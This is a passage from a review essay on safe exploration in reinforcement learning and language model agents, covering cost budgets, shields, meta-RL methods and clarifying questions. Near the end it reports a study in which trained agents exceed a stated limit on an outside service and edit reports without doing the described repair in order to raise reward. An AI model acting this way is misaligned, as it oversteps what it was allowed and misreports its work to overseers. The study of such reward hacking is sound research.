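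Much of this reduction follows from the schedule. The four budgets average 17.5, which is 30% below 25, so agents that use whatever budget they have would show about this difference if the stages were equally long. Still, the agents could spend most of training under a stricter limit and usually lose little reward, which is useful. The strict start had no clear lasting effect on the finished agents. In five of the six tasks, their final costs were about 24 to 26, close to the full budget, as were those of most agents with a fixed budget. Sootla and colleagues did not test what the agents would do without a budget.

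They also tried two controllers that raise or lower the budget in response to recent costs. On a pendulum task, both reduced the number of episodes that broke the limit, but only after an initial burst of violations. Sootla and colleagues consider such a burst inevitable for an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment.

*PACT* (2026) describes a curriculum for robot arms that does the opposite, raising the constraints from zero to full strength. Its robots start with a policy that can already do the task, and imposing all the constraints at once can push that policy into unfamiliar situations where it fails. Starting with strict constraints may therefore suit an untrained agent, which needs protection from its own early mistakes, better than one that can already do the task.

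### Learning caution where harm doesn't matter

The early burst of costs can instead happen in a laboratory or simulator. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) first train a guide there, without any information about the later task. The guide earns reward for moving around and has to keep its costs within a budget, so it learns to explore widely and safely.

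A new agent, the student, then learns the real task. The student starts each episode, but as soon as it incurs a cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student's reward at each step also includes a bonus for acting as the guide would:

task reward + β · log(probability that the guide would take this action)

The weight β rises when the student is unsafe and falls when it is safe, so the guide's influence fades as the student improves. The guide's safety carries over only if actions have the same costs in the laboratory and the real environment, and the real budget is at least as large as the laboratory budget.

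In three simulated navigation tasks, only this method and EGPO, of the seven compared, stayed within budget throughout training. Yang and colleagues also tested the students without their guides. Their own students were safe and performed well. The EGPO students, which had learned from demonstrations by an expert that already knew the task, were not safe on their own and might still have needed the expert.

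The source of the student's data also mattered. When only the guide acted during training, training was safe, but the student did not learn a policy that was both safe and good at the task. When only the student acted, it eventually became safe but broke the safety limit early in training. The students that did well had data from both safe behaviour and some mistakes of their own. The researchers left the guide's training out of their comparison, so the results don't show how much total harm the method would cause if mistakes in the laboratory did real harm.

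### Does a rescued agent learn to avoid the danger?

The closest tests of this question come from work on shields, which are programs that identify actions that are too risky and block them. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents trained with and without a shield on a game in which two snakes compete. When the researchers then ran all the agents without a shield, the one trained without it avoided safety violations better than any trained with it.

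This was true even when the agent lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked. The researchers suggest that the penalty came too early to be informative. The shielded agent lost points for a move that might lead to a collision some steps later, while the unshielded agent lost points for the collision itself. Penalizing blocked actions may therefore not replace experience of the accidents the shield prevents.

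*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) likewise warns that an agent will be "overly reliant" on a shield that disappears suddenly. It proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time, so the agent gradually faces the consequences of its choices. The learned curriculum in Lunar Lander also changed the protection in stages, and without the teacher, its students did much better than students that had only one kind of rescue.

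Protecting an agent against one harm can also make another more common. In the driving experiments of *ShieldNN* (2020), cars trained with a filter designed to prevent collisions with obstacles hit the curb more often, both in training and in later tests.

Encountering a danger doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to avoid it, though. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward in a grid with lava but broke the safety rule throughout training. Saunders and colleagues found a similar result in Pong.

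If the shield will stay on permanently, the agent should probably train with it. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares agents shielded from the start with agents shielded only after training. Those shielded from the start learned to do well within the shield's limits, whereas the others could have learned an unsafe strategy that the shield then kept interrupting. Relying on the shield does no harm while it works, but the agent may have little caution of its own if its owner removes the shield or uses the agent where the shield fails.

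The evidence therefore supports the worry about rescue when the agent never sees what the rescue prevents and the protection ends abruptly. There is less evidence about mild tasks. SCG's agents were safe on their final tasks, but SCG had moved them towards those tasks before training ended, and its cost thresholds allowed a little harm during training. Training an agent only on harmless tasks would be a harder test.

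These tests also provide little evidence about how agents explore after training. The students in Frozen Lake could see the whole map, and SCG's agents knew where the goal was. None of them had to decide whether to try something unknown. An agent can have a perfect record on such tests by following a safe route it knows well, even if it hasn't learned what to do when that route is blocked.

### An experiment on rescue and practice

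Frozen Lake is small enough for an experiment that could separate reliance on rescue from lack of practice. Researchers would train groups of students for the same number of steps with no rescue, free rescues, a limited number of rescues, or rescues that become rarer over time. Another group would train only on maps without danger. They would record how often each student was in a cell next to a dangerous one.

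They would then remove the teacher and start each student in those cells, where it can't avoid the danger by following its usual route. If rescued students have more accidents than unrescued ones with the same amount of practice there, the rescues have weakened their caution. If the difference disappears, the students lacked practice, and a teacher could fix this by letting them spend more time near the danger while still catching them.

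The researchers should also let every group keep learning without protection, and count the accidents each group has before it is as safe as the students that never had a teacher. If the rescued students have only a few accidents before they catch up, a curriculum with rescues reduces total harm, even though it leaves them careless at first. If they have thousands, the curriculum has mostly postponed the harm until after training.

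## Does learned caution carry over to new tasks, lifetimes and cost limits?

An agent that is safe by the end of training must also be safe in deployment, where it faces tasks its designers did not choose. If its weights no longer change, it keeps whatever balance between exploration and caution it learned in training.

The earlier choice between a known and an unknown option shows how learned behavior can fail under new conditions. Suppose an agent trains on ten-step lifetimes, and the unknown option is good one time in four. Each bad try has a cost of 1, and the limit is an expected cost of 1 per lifetime. Trying the option once gains 1 on average and has an expected cost of 0.75, so the agent learns to try it. If the option is good only one time in ten after training, trying it loses 0.8 per lifetime on average. If the odds stay the same but the lifetime is only three steps, trying it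 loses 0.75 on average. If the owner instead lowers the cost limit to 0.5, trying the option still gains 1 on average but exceeds the limit. Too much caution can also carry over. An agent trained on three-step lifetimes never tries the option, so in a 100-step lifetime it misses out on 23.5 on average.

An agent may therefore handle new tasks but not a new lifetime or a new cost limit. Most of the evidence is about tasks and cost limits.

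### Keeping every episode within budget

In Moeini and colleagues' version of the CMDP, an agent with fixed weights has to stay within budget in every episode of a new task. They designed a training method, SCARED, for this problem.

A standard algorithm would give each episode's limit its own multiplier, a price on cost that rises while the agent is over the limit. This requires the designer to fix the number of episodes in advance. If some training runs contain fewer episodes, the multipliers for later episodes also get fewer updates, which makes training unstable. A single shared multiplier λ avoids both problems, but it would keep penalising episodes that are already within budget. SCARED therefore counts only the excess and trains the agent to maximise

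total return − λ · Σ max(0, E[C_k] − d)

Here C_k is the cost of episode k and d is the budget. Suppose the budget is 8 and five episodes have expected costs of 12, 9, 5, 4 and 4. Only the first two exceed the budget, by 4 and 1, so the penalty is 5λ. Without the cut-off at zero, the other three would contribute −11λ and outweigh the excess. The multiplier then rises in proportion to the largest excess, here 4, and falls only when the episode with the highest expected cost is under budget.

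Moeini and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that if the policy and the multiplier both stop changing, the policy is the best one that meets every limit. They do not prove that training reaches such a point.

The multiplier is used only during training. After training, the agent receives its remaining budget as an input, which starts at d in each episode and falls with each cost. Each training task has a newly drawn budget, so the network can learn to adjust its behaviour to it.

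### New places and familiar dangers

Many tests of adaptation use new tasks that lie between the training tasks. Moeini and colleagues compare this to training with goals on the black squares of a chessboard and testing on the white ones, where an agent can succeed by blending routes it already knows. To make the test harder, they placed most goals and obstacles near the centre of the map in training and near the edge in testing.

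In the simplest version, the agent starts in the middle of a nine-by-nine grid and sees only its own position. Each step onto one of 25 obstacles adds 1 to its cost, while reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent has 50 episodes in each grid. In the test, most obstacles are near the edge, so an agent that had only memorised where they tended to be in training would be careful in the middle and careless near the edge.

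Other tests used simulated point and car robots that could not sense goals or hazards from a distance, and running robots with a hidden speed limit. The speed limits in these tests were new but came from the range used in training.

In every environment, SCARED's returns rose and its costs fell over the episodes. Moeini and colleagues report, with curves but no table of figures, that it outperformed every method they compared it with. One of these was safe algorithm distillation (Safe AD), in which a transformer imitates the logged progress of a safe reinforcement learning algorithm. In the grid, Safe AD learned in a similar way but more slowly. With the point and car robots, its returns improved but its costs did not fall. With a four-legged running robot, its costs rose and its returns fell.

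These results are good evidence that caution can carry over to new places, but not that it carries over to new kinds of danger. The agent gets a clear cost signal from each hazard and can continue after hitting it, so it can find an obstacle by stepping on it and avoid that cell from then on. Training also included some edge obstacles, though they were rare. By the formula in the study's main text, a corner of the grid had about a seventeenth of the centre's weight when obstacle positions were drawn.

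A harder test would add a few different-looking obstacles that end the agent's whole lifetime if it hits one. An agent that learns only from collisions could not learn to avoid these in time. An agent that had learned to distrust unfamiliar things might avoid them, much as the reward ensembles described earlier led an agent to ask for help with unfamiliar pictures.

### Adapting the weights safely

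Other methods update the agent's weights during deployment. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, first train a starting policy that meets the safety limits in every training task. Their method, SafeMeta, then adapts this policy to a new task in steps. Each step makes an action more likely if it is expected to bring more reward than the starting policy usually gets, and less likely if it is expected to bring more cost. Each step is quick to compute because an exact formula gives the new policy.

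If the starting policy is safe in the new task and the settings are right, every adapted policy is also safe and gets at least as much reward as the starting policy. But strict safety reduces the reward, because the agent's performance is then guaranteed only relative to policies that stay some distance below the cost limit. A designer who accepts small violations can aim for the true optimum.

The guarantee also assumes that the test task is known, as Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) point out in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*. They offer an algorithm for unknown tasks. In training, the algorithm collects good policies for a sample of tasks, along with one policy that is safe in all of them. On a new task, it mixes these policies and adjusts the mixture as it learns about the task. With high probability, every policy it uses is safe.

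This result covers tasks drawn from the training distribution, and it requires a single policy that is safe by a margin in every task. Such a policy exists if the agent can always wait or keep to a known option, but not if it has to choose between two corridors that look the same in every building, when the left one is dangerous in some buildings and the right one in others. In a related setting, *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds on constraint violations that improve as tasks become more similar. The bounds are therefore weaker when a new task is unlike the old ones, which is when an agent most needs a guarantee.

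Xu and Zhu report strict compliance with the limits in their own experiments. When Moeini and colleagues tested SafeMeta with the running robots, it earned fairly high returns but did not reduce its violations as it adapted. Those tests used freshly drawn budgets, so SafeMeta's starting policy may have been unsafe, in which case the guarantee would not apply.

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* makes safety depend on both the agent's physical state and its beliefs about the task. For each combination, the method learns the probability that the agent can stay out of danger indefinitely, and uses it to filter actions. For example, a bend in the road could count as unsafe until the car has found that the road is dry. But the agent learns to form these beliefs in training, and Zintgraf and colleagues expect such beliefs to be wrong outside the training distribution.

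### Training several levels of robustness

A designer can also prepare an agent for tasks beyond the training set. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that learns to search one area for a target. When targets can also lie slightly outside that area, the robot explores badly and fails to adapt. The paper's method, DiAMetR, trains a policy to minimize expected regret under the worst task distribution within a distance ε of the original one. A model trained on the original tasks generates new ones, for instance with targets farther out.

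Nobody knows the right level of robustness, ε, in advance. If ε is large, the policy has to prepare for many possibilities and adapts slowly, but if it is small, the policy fails when the tasks change a lot. In a simplified search problem, Ajay and colleagues show that the extra regret grows roughly with the square root of how many times too large or too small the chosen ε is. If the training tasks never include a target outside the original area, a policy with no added robustness may never look there, which makes its extra regret infinite.

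DiAMetR therefore trains several policies with increasing values of ε. At test time, it uses Thompson sampling over 250 trial lifetimes to choose among them, based on how much reward each has earned. In four simulated robot tasks, it matched or outperformed RL², VariBAD and HyperX, even though those methods had the same 250 lifetimes for further training. Its lead grew as the test tasks became less like the training tasks, but its own performance also declined.

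A robust policy in this sense searches more widely. Ajay and colleagues explicitly distinguish this from acting more conservatively, and they measured return, not harm. Because the agent chooses by trial, it will also spend some lifetimes using a policy that doesn't suit its surroundings, which could be dangerous outside a simulator. A safer version might train policies with different levels of caution, start with the most cautious, and switch to a bolder one only if the costs so far are low enough. The DiAMetR experiments did not test this.

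### New cost budgets

SCARED's total return rose in every environment as its owner raised the cost budget. Its highest-cost episode stayed close to the limit, and nearly all episodes were within it. SafeMeta's performance did not vary with the budget. In the grid, Safe AD's return fell as its budget rose, although a larger budget should never force an agent to earn less.

Safe AD had little chance to learn the right response, because an agent that learns by imitation can only pick up the kinds of exploration in its training histories. Safe AD's histories came from an algorithm with cost limits of 0, 2.5 and 5 in the grid and 0 everywhere else. The tests used budgets of up to 10 in the grid and up to 50 for the point and car robots.

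Several of the same researchers tried to provide better histories in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Kwon, Moeini and their co-authors wrote a teacher program that has access only to what the student will later see. It searches for the hidden goal or speed limit, then switches to an expert policy that makes use of what it found within the remaining budget. In a 13-by-13 grid, the searching teacher tries a new move with probability

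0.1 + 0.9 · B/15

where B is the remaining budget, out of a maximum of 15. Otherwise it waits. With its full budget it always tries something new, and with 5 left it does so 40% of the time. It never repeats a move that incurred a cost. After two waits in a row it must try something, however, so even an empty budget only slows the search.

The researchers drew a new starting budget for each training history. For comparison, they trained other students on histories that all began with the maximum budget. Those students had seen a small budget only after the teacher had used the rest, so starting them with smaller budgets directly tested transfer.

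In the grid, Safe AD students trained on varied starting budgets reached a final return of 0.89, compared with 0.73 for those trained on a single budget. Their average cost per episode was also about 0.8 lower, and they went over budget in 23% of episodes instead of 31%. In the other environments, varied budgets also raised Safe AD's return but did not reliably reduce its costs. With the point robot, for example, the return nearly doubled and the cost rose slightly.

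### Adjusting caution at work

The same study tested a correction called A-Lag, which makes the agent more cautious after it overspends. An added part of the network predicts the immediate cost ĉ(a) of each action a. If π(a) is the probability that the trained policy gives to the action, the agent chooses it with probability proportional to

π(a) · exp(−λ · ĉ(a))

The multiplier λ starts at 0. After each episode it changes by

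λ_max · (cost − budget) / B_max

and always stays between 0 and λ_max. Here B_max is the largest training budget, and the researchers set λ_max for each environment using training tasks. The network's weights don't change. In the grid, λ_max is 1 and B_max is 15, so if an agent with a budget of 5 incurs a cost of 11 in its first episode, λ rises to 0.4. An action whose predicted cost is one unit higher than another's then loses about a third of its relative probability.

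The table compares Safe AD with A-Lag on the test tasks. For the point and car robots, the final return is the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal.

| Task | Final return, Safe AD / A-Lag | Average cost per episode, Safe AD / A-Lag | Episodes over budget, Safe AD / A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.894 / 0.832 | 3.85 / 3.45 | 22.9% / 18.0% |
| Point robot | 0.173 / 0.164 | 10.04 / 9.69 | 13.9% / 13.7% |
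| Car robot | 0.489 / 0.461 | 14.77 / 11.80 | 20.7% / 16.4% |
| Half-cheetah | 206.7 / 218.5 | 3.70 / 3.59 | 12.3% / 15.8% |
| Four-legged robot | 350.9 / 286.4 | 5.55 / 4.08 | 35.6% / 18.4% |

A-Lag had a lower average cost in all five environments and a lower final return in four. It still went over budget in about one in six episodes. These overruns don't necessarily break the formal limit, which applies to expected cost, but an owner who sets a budget of 5 might not expect them.

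Average cost doesn't show how often or how far a model goes over budget. With the half-cheetah, A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD but went over budget more often. With the four-legged robot, A-Lag went over about half as often as Safe AD, but by about 12 each time instead of 6. In the grid, a third model almost never found the goal, but it went over budget the least often of the three, in 10.8% of episodes.

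The multiplier accounted for only part of the improvement. Letting it adapt, rather than holding it at 0, lowered the average cost in four of the five environments and the share of episodes over budget in all five. For the four-legged robot, however, it raised the average cost from 3.54 to 4.08. A-Lag's advantage over Safe AD also depended on the training data. With half as many histories and varying mixes of strong and weak experts, A-Lag had the lower average cost in 16 of 25 comparisons.

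The teacher may be partly responsible for the students exceeding the cost limit. With the weaker of its two experts, the teacher exceeded the limit in a third of its episodes with the car robot. But in the grid it did so in only about 5% of episodes, compared with 23% for its Safe AD students on the test layouts. The students may have imitated the teacher imperfectly, or the new layouts may have been harder. Running the teacher on the test layouts would have helped to separate these explanations, but the researchers did not do this.

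A-Lag also reacts late. It predicts only the cost of the next step, so it can miss an action that leads to harm several steps later. Because λ starts at 0, it provides no correction in the first episode. In every environment, A-Lag exceeded the cost limit less often, and by less on average, after that episode. This makes it a poor fit for harm that the agent can't undo, which has to be prevented from the first episode.

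Both studies tested only budgets within the training range, in the grid and with the point and car robots. An owner who wanted a car robot to touch no hazards would set a budget of 0, but the car robots had never started an episode with less than 10 and had reached 0 only by using up a larger budget. To test transfer properly, researchers could train agents on budgets from 10 to 50, then give them budgets of 0, 5 and 100, and in some runs change the budget halfway through a lifetime.

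### New lifetimes

Neither study tested agents on lifetimes they had not trained for. SCARED was trained and tested on 50 episodes per task in the grid and 20 elsewhere, and the students in the A-Lag study had as many episodes as their teacher. The existing evidence on new lifetimes is about reward. Lange and Sprekeler's agents did worse when the lifetime changed, while DeepMind's AdA used extra episodes well.

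The same behaviour can have a much higher average cost per episode over a shorter lifetime. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 10 while exploring in its first episode and 2 in every later one. Its average cost is 2.16 over 50 episodes, but 6 over two episodes. A low average cost in a long test is therefore weak evidence of how safe the agent would be over a short lifetime.

In a longer lifetime, the agent's memory may run out. An agent that avoids an obstacle because of an earlier collision needs to remember that collision. SCARED's memory holds 1,500 steps, enough for 50 episodes of 30 steps or 20 episodes of 75. In a longer lifetime, the earliest collisions would drop out of memory, and the agent might hit the same obstacles again. When Moeini and colleagues cut the memory to 150 steps in the grid, SCARED performed poorly.

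The students in the A-Lag study may have had this problem even at their usual lifetime. In the grid, they trained on stretches of 100 steps, or just over three episodes, while their teacher's memory covered all 50. With the four-legged robot, the stretches covered two episodes out of ten. Safe AD went over budget less often in the second episode than in the first, but the rate rose again over the remaining episodes. This pattern is consistent with forgetting, although the study did not test that explanation.

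An experiment on lifetimes could use the same grids and budgets throughout. Researchers would train some agents on 5 episodes per task, some on 50 and some on a mixture, then test each group on 5, 50 and 200. Half of the agents in each group would receive the number of remaining episodes as an input. The researchers would record the cost of every episode and how often agents hit the same obstacle again. If the agents trained on a mixture explore less when lifetimes are short, they have learned to fit their caution to the time available. If repeated collisions become common once the memory is full, agents will need a lasting record of the dangers they have found as well as varied training lifetimes.

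## Do language model agents explore as their training tasks taught them?

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict large amounts of human text. It therefore starts with expectations about how a website, a command line or a locked door works, whereas most agents in the bandit and maze experiments started from random weights. To turn the model into an agent, a developer connects it to a program that carries out some of what it writes, for instance by running code, searching the web or sending an email. The developer then trains it by reinforcement learning on task environments. The developer chooses those environments but has much less control over the habits the model brings from text.

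Some of these collections are now partly automatic. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including websites, Android phones and software projects, and can add difficulties that are rare in the real ones. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that most language agents still train in a narrow set of fixed environments and that their performance often collapses when the rules change.

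### Exploring without special training

In 2024, language models explored poorly even in simple bandit problems. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of five arms, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a basic prompt and 500 pulls, GPT-4 permanently stopped choosing the best arm in more than 60% of runs. Only one combination of model and prompt explored satisfactorily: GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a summary of each arm's average payout calculated by the researchers' program. GPT-4 failed again without the summary.

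The models sometimes failed to explore even when they knew how. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) asked the largest of Google's Gemma 2 models to work through UCB, the bandit algorithm described earlier. In 87% of cases, the model correctly identified the arm UCB would choose. When its calculation was right, it pulled that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pulled the arm that looked best among those it had already tried.

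Newer models have had similar trouble in other tasks. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 on three search problems. One was a tree with hidden rewards, in which some branches started well but led nowhere and others started badly but ended well. With 36 queries, GPT-5 found 58% of the highest possible reward, while a few lines of code that mixed random search with following good branches found 94%. Only the best reward counted, so a bad query used up a turn but didn't lower the score. Splitting the queries among several independent runs and keeping the best result helped the models, although an ideal searcher would have gained nothing from it.

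The GPT-5 result came from running the model without its reasoning mode, and developers have since released stronger models, so it doesn't show what current agents can do. It may not have been typical of the best models at the time either. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put agents in three simulated text worlds with no task and asked them to find out as much as they could in 100 steps. They measured how much of a prepared list of places, objects and possible actions each agent discovered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% on average, GPT-4.1 found 49.3%, and an untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model found 28.5%.

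### Training can widen or narrow the search

Reinforcement learning made two Qwen models much better at their training tasks but worse at exploring. After Ye and colleagues trained the Qwen3 model to complete tasks in the same three worlds, it discovered only 18.8% of the list. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell from 22.2% to 12.6%. In the worlds where it had previously taken 37 to 63 steps before stopping, it now stopped after 7 to 12.

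Schmied and colleagues found the opposite with bandits. Training the smallest Gemma model on many different bandits raised the share of arms it tried by 12 percentage points, although the share fell at first. When they added a reward of 1 for each new arm the model tried, the share rose to about 70%, compared with 50% after ordinary training. When they instead trained the model to imitate UCB, it did about as well as UCB. Like the recurrent network that Duan and colleagues trained to imitate the Gittins index, the model could carry out a better strategy than it had found by trial and error.

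The training tasks probably explain much of the difference. In a bandit, an agent can't know which arm is best without trying several. In a household task, the instructions may contain almost everything the agent needs to know, so looking into every cupboard wastes time. Ye and colleagues' agents had also never trained on anything like the test without a task. Some of the drop may be because they had learned to stop early when there was nothing to complete, not because they would refuse to search when a task required it.

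However, the narrower habits did cause trouble in tasks. Among failed attempts, agents trained only on tasks repeated an earlier action 63.4% of the time and never recovered from an error. Ye and colleagues then trained another group on five task attempts for each exploratory attempt, which was rewarded for discoveries. Repetition fell to 24.9%, and the agents recovered from 20.1% of errors. Average task success for the Qwen3 model rose from 73.9% to 77.2%, or to 79.5% when it could look around first. The mixed training also helped when the researchers moved objects or changed what an action required. But the exploration reward counted only discoveries, so an agent that broke something by opening a cupboard would still have earned reward for what it found inside.

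### What several attempts teach

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the RL² idea to language models. Its method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure the agent writes a short reflection, which it can read during the next attempt. Training gives early actions partial credit for later success, multiplying the reward by 0.6 for each attempt in between.

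They trained Qwen3-4B this way on two puzzle games, Sokoban and Minesweeper, and on Webshop, a simulated online shop. The table compares the resulting agent with the strongest one they trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same number of attempts per training step.

| Task | Ordinary training: success within 1 / 2 / 3 attempts | LaMer: success within 1 / 2 / 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|
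| Sokoban | 41.6% / 43.6% / 44.1% | 42.4% / 52.0% / 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% / 54.9% / 55.1% | 44.1% / 66.4% / 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% / 74.6% / 75.2% | 67.8% / 84.4% / 89.1% |

The ordinary agent gained little from a second attempt. LaMer's agent gained a great deal, but it did worse than the ordinary agent on the first attempt in Minesweeper and Webshop. Lange and Sprekeler found the same effect of lifetime in their maze. The right amount of exploration therefore depends on how the owner will use the agent. From the Webshop figures, an owner who allows three attempts can expect about 0.59 failed attempts per task from LaMer and 0.77 from the ordinary agent. With only one attempt, the figures are 0.32 for LaMer and 0.27 for the ordinary agent, so the ordinary agent is the safer choice if a failed attempt means an order that nobody can cancel.

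To measure exploration more directly, the researchers sampled many attempts at each task and calculated how varied they were. After ordinary training, the model's attempts varied much less than the untrained model's, while LaMer preserved more of that variety. The untrained model had the most varied attempts but the lowest success rate, so variety alone doesn't show useful exploration. The gain from one attempt to the next is better evidence.

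*MAGE* (2026) uses a similar series of episodes for agents that play against a pool of opponents, and bases the training reward on the final episode. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) also repeats a task and lets the agent keep a record of every earlier episode. Training that counts only the last episode has the weakness Norman and Clune pointed out with their robot chef, because losses in earlier episodes don't reduce the agent's reward.

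### Do these habits reach unfamiliar tasks?

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest test of transfer. Its method, Paprika, trains Llama 3.1 8B on ten groups of text games that require the agent to gather information, such as twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship and a murder mystery. The model plays each game many times. Training then makes it more likely to play as it did in its quickest success and less likely to play as it did in a randomly chosen worse attempt. Training on about 22,500 recorded attempts raised average success by 47% of its original level.

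The researchers then left out one group of tasks at a time during training and tested the model on it. After training on everything except bandits, the model picked the best arm 62.25% of the time, compared with 42.25% before training. It also improved on other left-out groups, but hardly at all on Mastermind. A model can therefore learn something from word games about how to gather information and apply it to bandits.

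In this bandit, unlike most of those discussed so far, rewards from the 20 trial pulls didn't count, and the agent scored only by naming the best arm at the end. It gave up no reward by exploring, so the result doesn't show whether it would sacrifice reward to learn something, or whether it would avoid an arm that might do damage.

Tajwar and colleagues also tried a curriculum that favoured groups of tasks where the model's results varied most relative to their average. In the game twenty questions, it beat random selection by 1.4 percentage points after three rounds. They acknowledge that their method needs a starting model that sometimes behaves well, because otherwise it has no successes to learn from.

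LaMer also transferred to household tasks a little further from its training. Its agent trained on four kinds of task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a home, and was then tested on two new kinds. When it had to cool an object and put it somewhere, it succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% after ordinary training. When it had to find and place two objects, the figures were 50.2% and 36.0%. The rooms and available actions were still familiar. In a different kind of environment, an agent may apply a routine that doesn't suit the task. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes one case in which a model trained in ALFWorld had to answer questions by searching for information and got stuck repeating the same searches and answers.

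### Why a rare habit may never grow

An untrained model's habits matter because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this in a puzzle where they controlled everything the model had read. A key normally opens a chest, but it jams one time in five. Occasionally the lock has changed, the key never works, and the agent needs a hammer. If the lock changes with probability v, the chance that it has changed after k failures of the key is

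v / (v + (1 − v) · 0.2ᵏ)

With v = 5%, this chance is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Given the game's rewards, the agent should switch to the hammer once the chance passes about 44%, so it should try the key twice before switching.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million written games. When the games contained sensible switching, the models switched at about the rate the formula gives. After two failures, they chose the hammer 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised that rate to 77% and lowered the rate after a single failure from 22% to 10%. Training therefore made the models bolder or more cautious depending on which earned more reward, as the first view predicts.

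They then made timely switching rarer in the written games. When it appeared in at most one of every 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned to switch. Training made switching even less likely in these runs, because the key usually worked and kept earning reward. When switching was slightly more common, most runs learned it either for all nine tested obstacles or for none.

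The training algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. If all the attempts fail, the group teaches nothing. Suppose one attempt has probability p of switching and winning. A group of N attempts then contains at least one such success with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Adding this up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of useful groups. Runs where this number was about 35 had even odds of learning to switch. If p is 1%, reaching 35 takes about 890 groups of four, or 3,600 attempts. With groups of 256, it takes only 38 groups but 9,700 attempts, since a second success in a group adds little. The threshold depended on model size and training details, so 35 may not apply to other agents. But the general explanation was supported when one of the failing settings was given four or eight times as much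 training, and 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

This is a second way training can fail to find the policy its tasks reward. Unlike in Norman and Clune's trap, the right action here earns reward whenever the agent tries it at the right time, but the agent hardly ever does. The same could happen with caution. If a model almost never stops to ask a question before deleting a file, training on a task that rewards asking may have too few examples to reinforce. Nobody has tested this, but designers could estimate p for such a question before training.

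### Training agents to ask and to check

Several groups have trained language models to ask for missing information. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a company's operating loss when the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. Many models choose a year without asking. The paper's method, CIGAsk, uses one part of the reward to teach the model when to ask and another to favour questions that recover the missing fact. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards agents for the quality of their clarifying questions and not for completing the task, yet reports that they completed more tasks in shorter conversations.

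In that setting, asking saved work. The result may not apply to an agent that works alone for hours, where each question interrupts somebody and, by the earlier calculation, is worthwhile only if enough later decisions depend on the answer. These studies also deal mainly with unclear requests. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that using a tool too early can cause irreversible mistakes, and that standard training gives models little guidance on when to ask. But we can't tell from a higher success rate whether an agent pauses before irreversible steps in particular. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) takes the simpler approach of using a prompt to let agents quit when a situation looks risky or ambiguous. This requires no training, though an agent that quits leaves the work unfinished.

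Later training for helpfulness might also erase an agent's caution. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this in ToolEmu, a simulation in which one language model scores another's actions separately for safety and helpfulness. Agents trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of their gain in safety. This is encouraging, but helpfulness training does not necessarily reward breaking rules, so the result may not hold for training that does.

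### When breaking a rule pays

In one task that Shen (2026) built for *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, an agent completes computing jobs with the help of an outside service, and its instructions limit how much of the service it may use. The agent can finish the required work within the limit, but its tools let it exceed the limit, and doing so completes more work and earns more reward than any permitted strategy. In other tasks, the agent can raise its score by changing a report without doing the repair that the report describes.

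Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B on mixtures of ordinary tasks and tasks containing a conflict. When only a quarter of the training tasks contained a conflict, the agent broke the rule and gained by it in 97.9% of test attempts on the outside-service task after 128 training updates. It also did more real work when it had permission to use the service freely, so a developer who looked only at output would have seen an improvement.

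It may seem odd that a quarter of the tasks could have such a large effect. Unlike in the bandits, however, the agent can see from its instructions which kind of task it is in. It can behave one way when the limit applies and another way when it doesn't, so ignoring the limit earns the most reward however rare those tasks are. The mix then affects mainly how soon training discovers this. (This explanation follows from the Bayes-optimal argument. Shen did not test it separately.)

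Some violations appeared after training in tasks where the untrained model had shown none, but the untrained model may already have broken the rules occasionally. The tests typically used 48 attempts, and a model that breaks a rule 5% of the time has about a 9% chance of showing no violations in 48. Training involves many more attempts, so it can find and reinforce behaviour that a short test misses.

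Shen's remedy was to subtract 1 from the reward whenever the agent broke a rule at any point in a task. In principle, obeying pays best when

penalty > best reward with a violation − best reward without one

If these rewards are 0.8 and 0.5, any penalty above 0.3 is enough, provided the program detects every violation, as it could in Shen's environments. If it missed some, a penalty of 1 would work only if the program caught more than 30% of violations.

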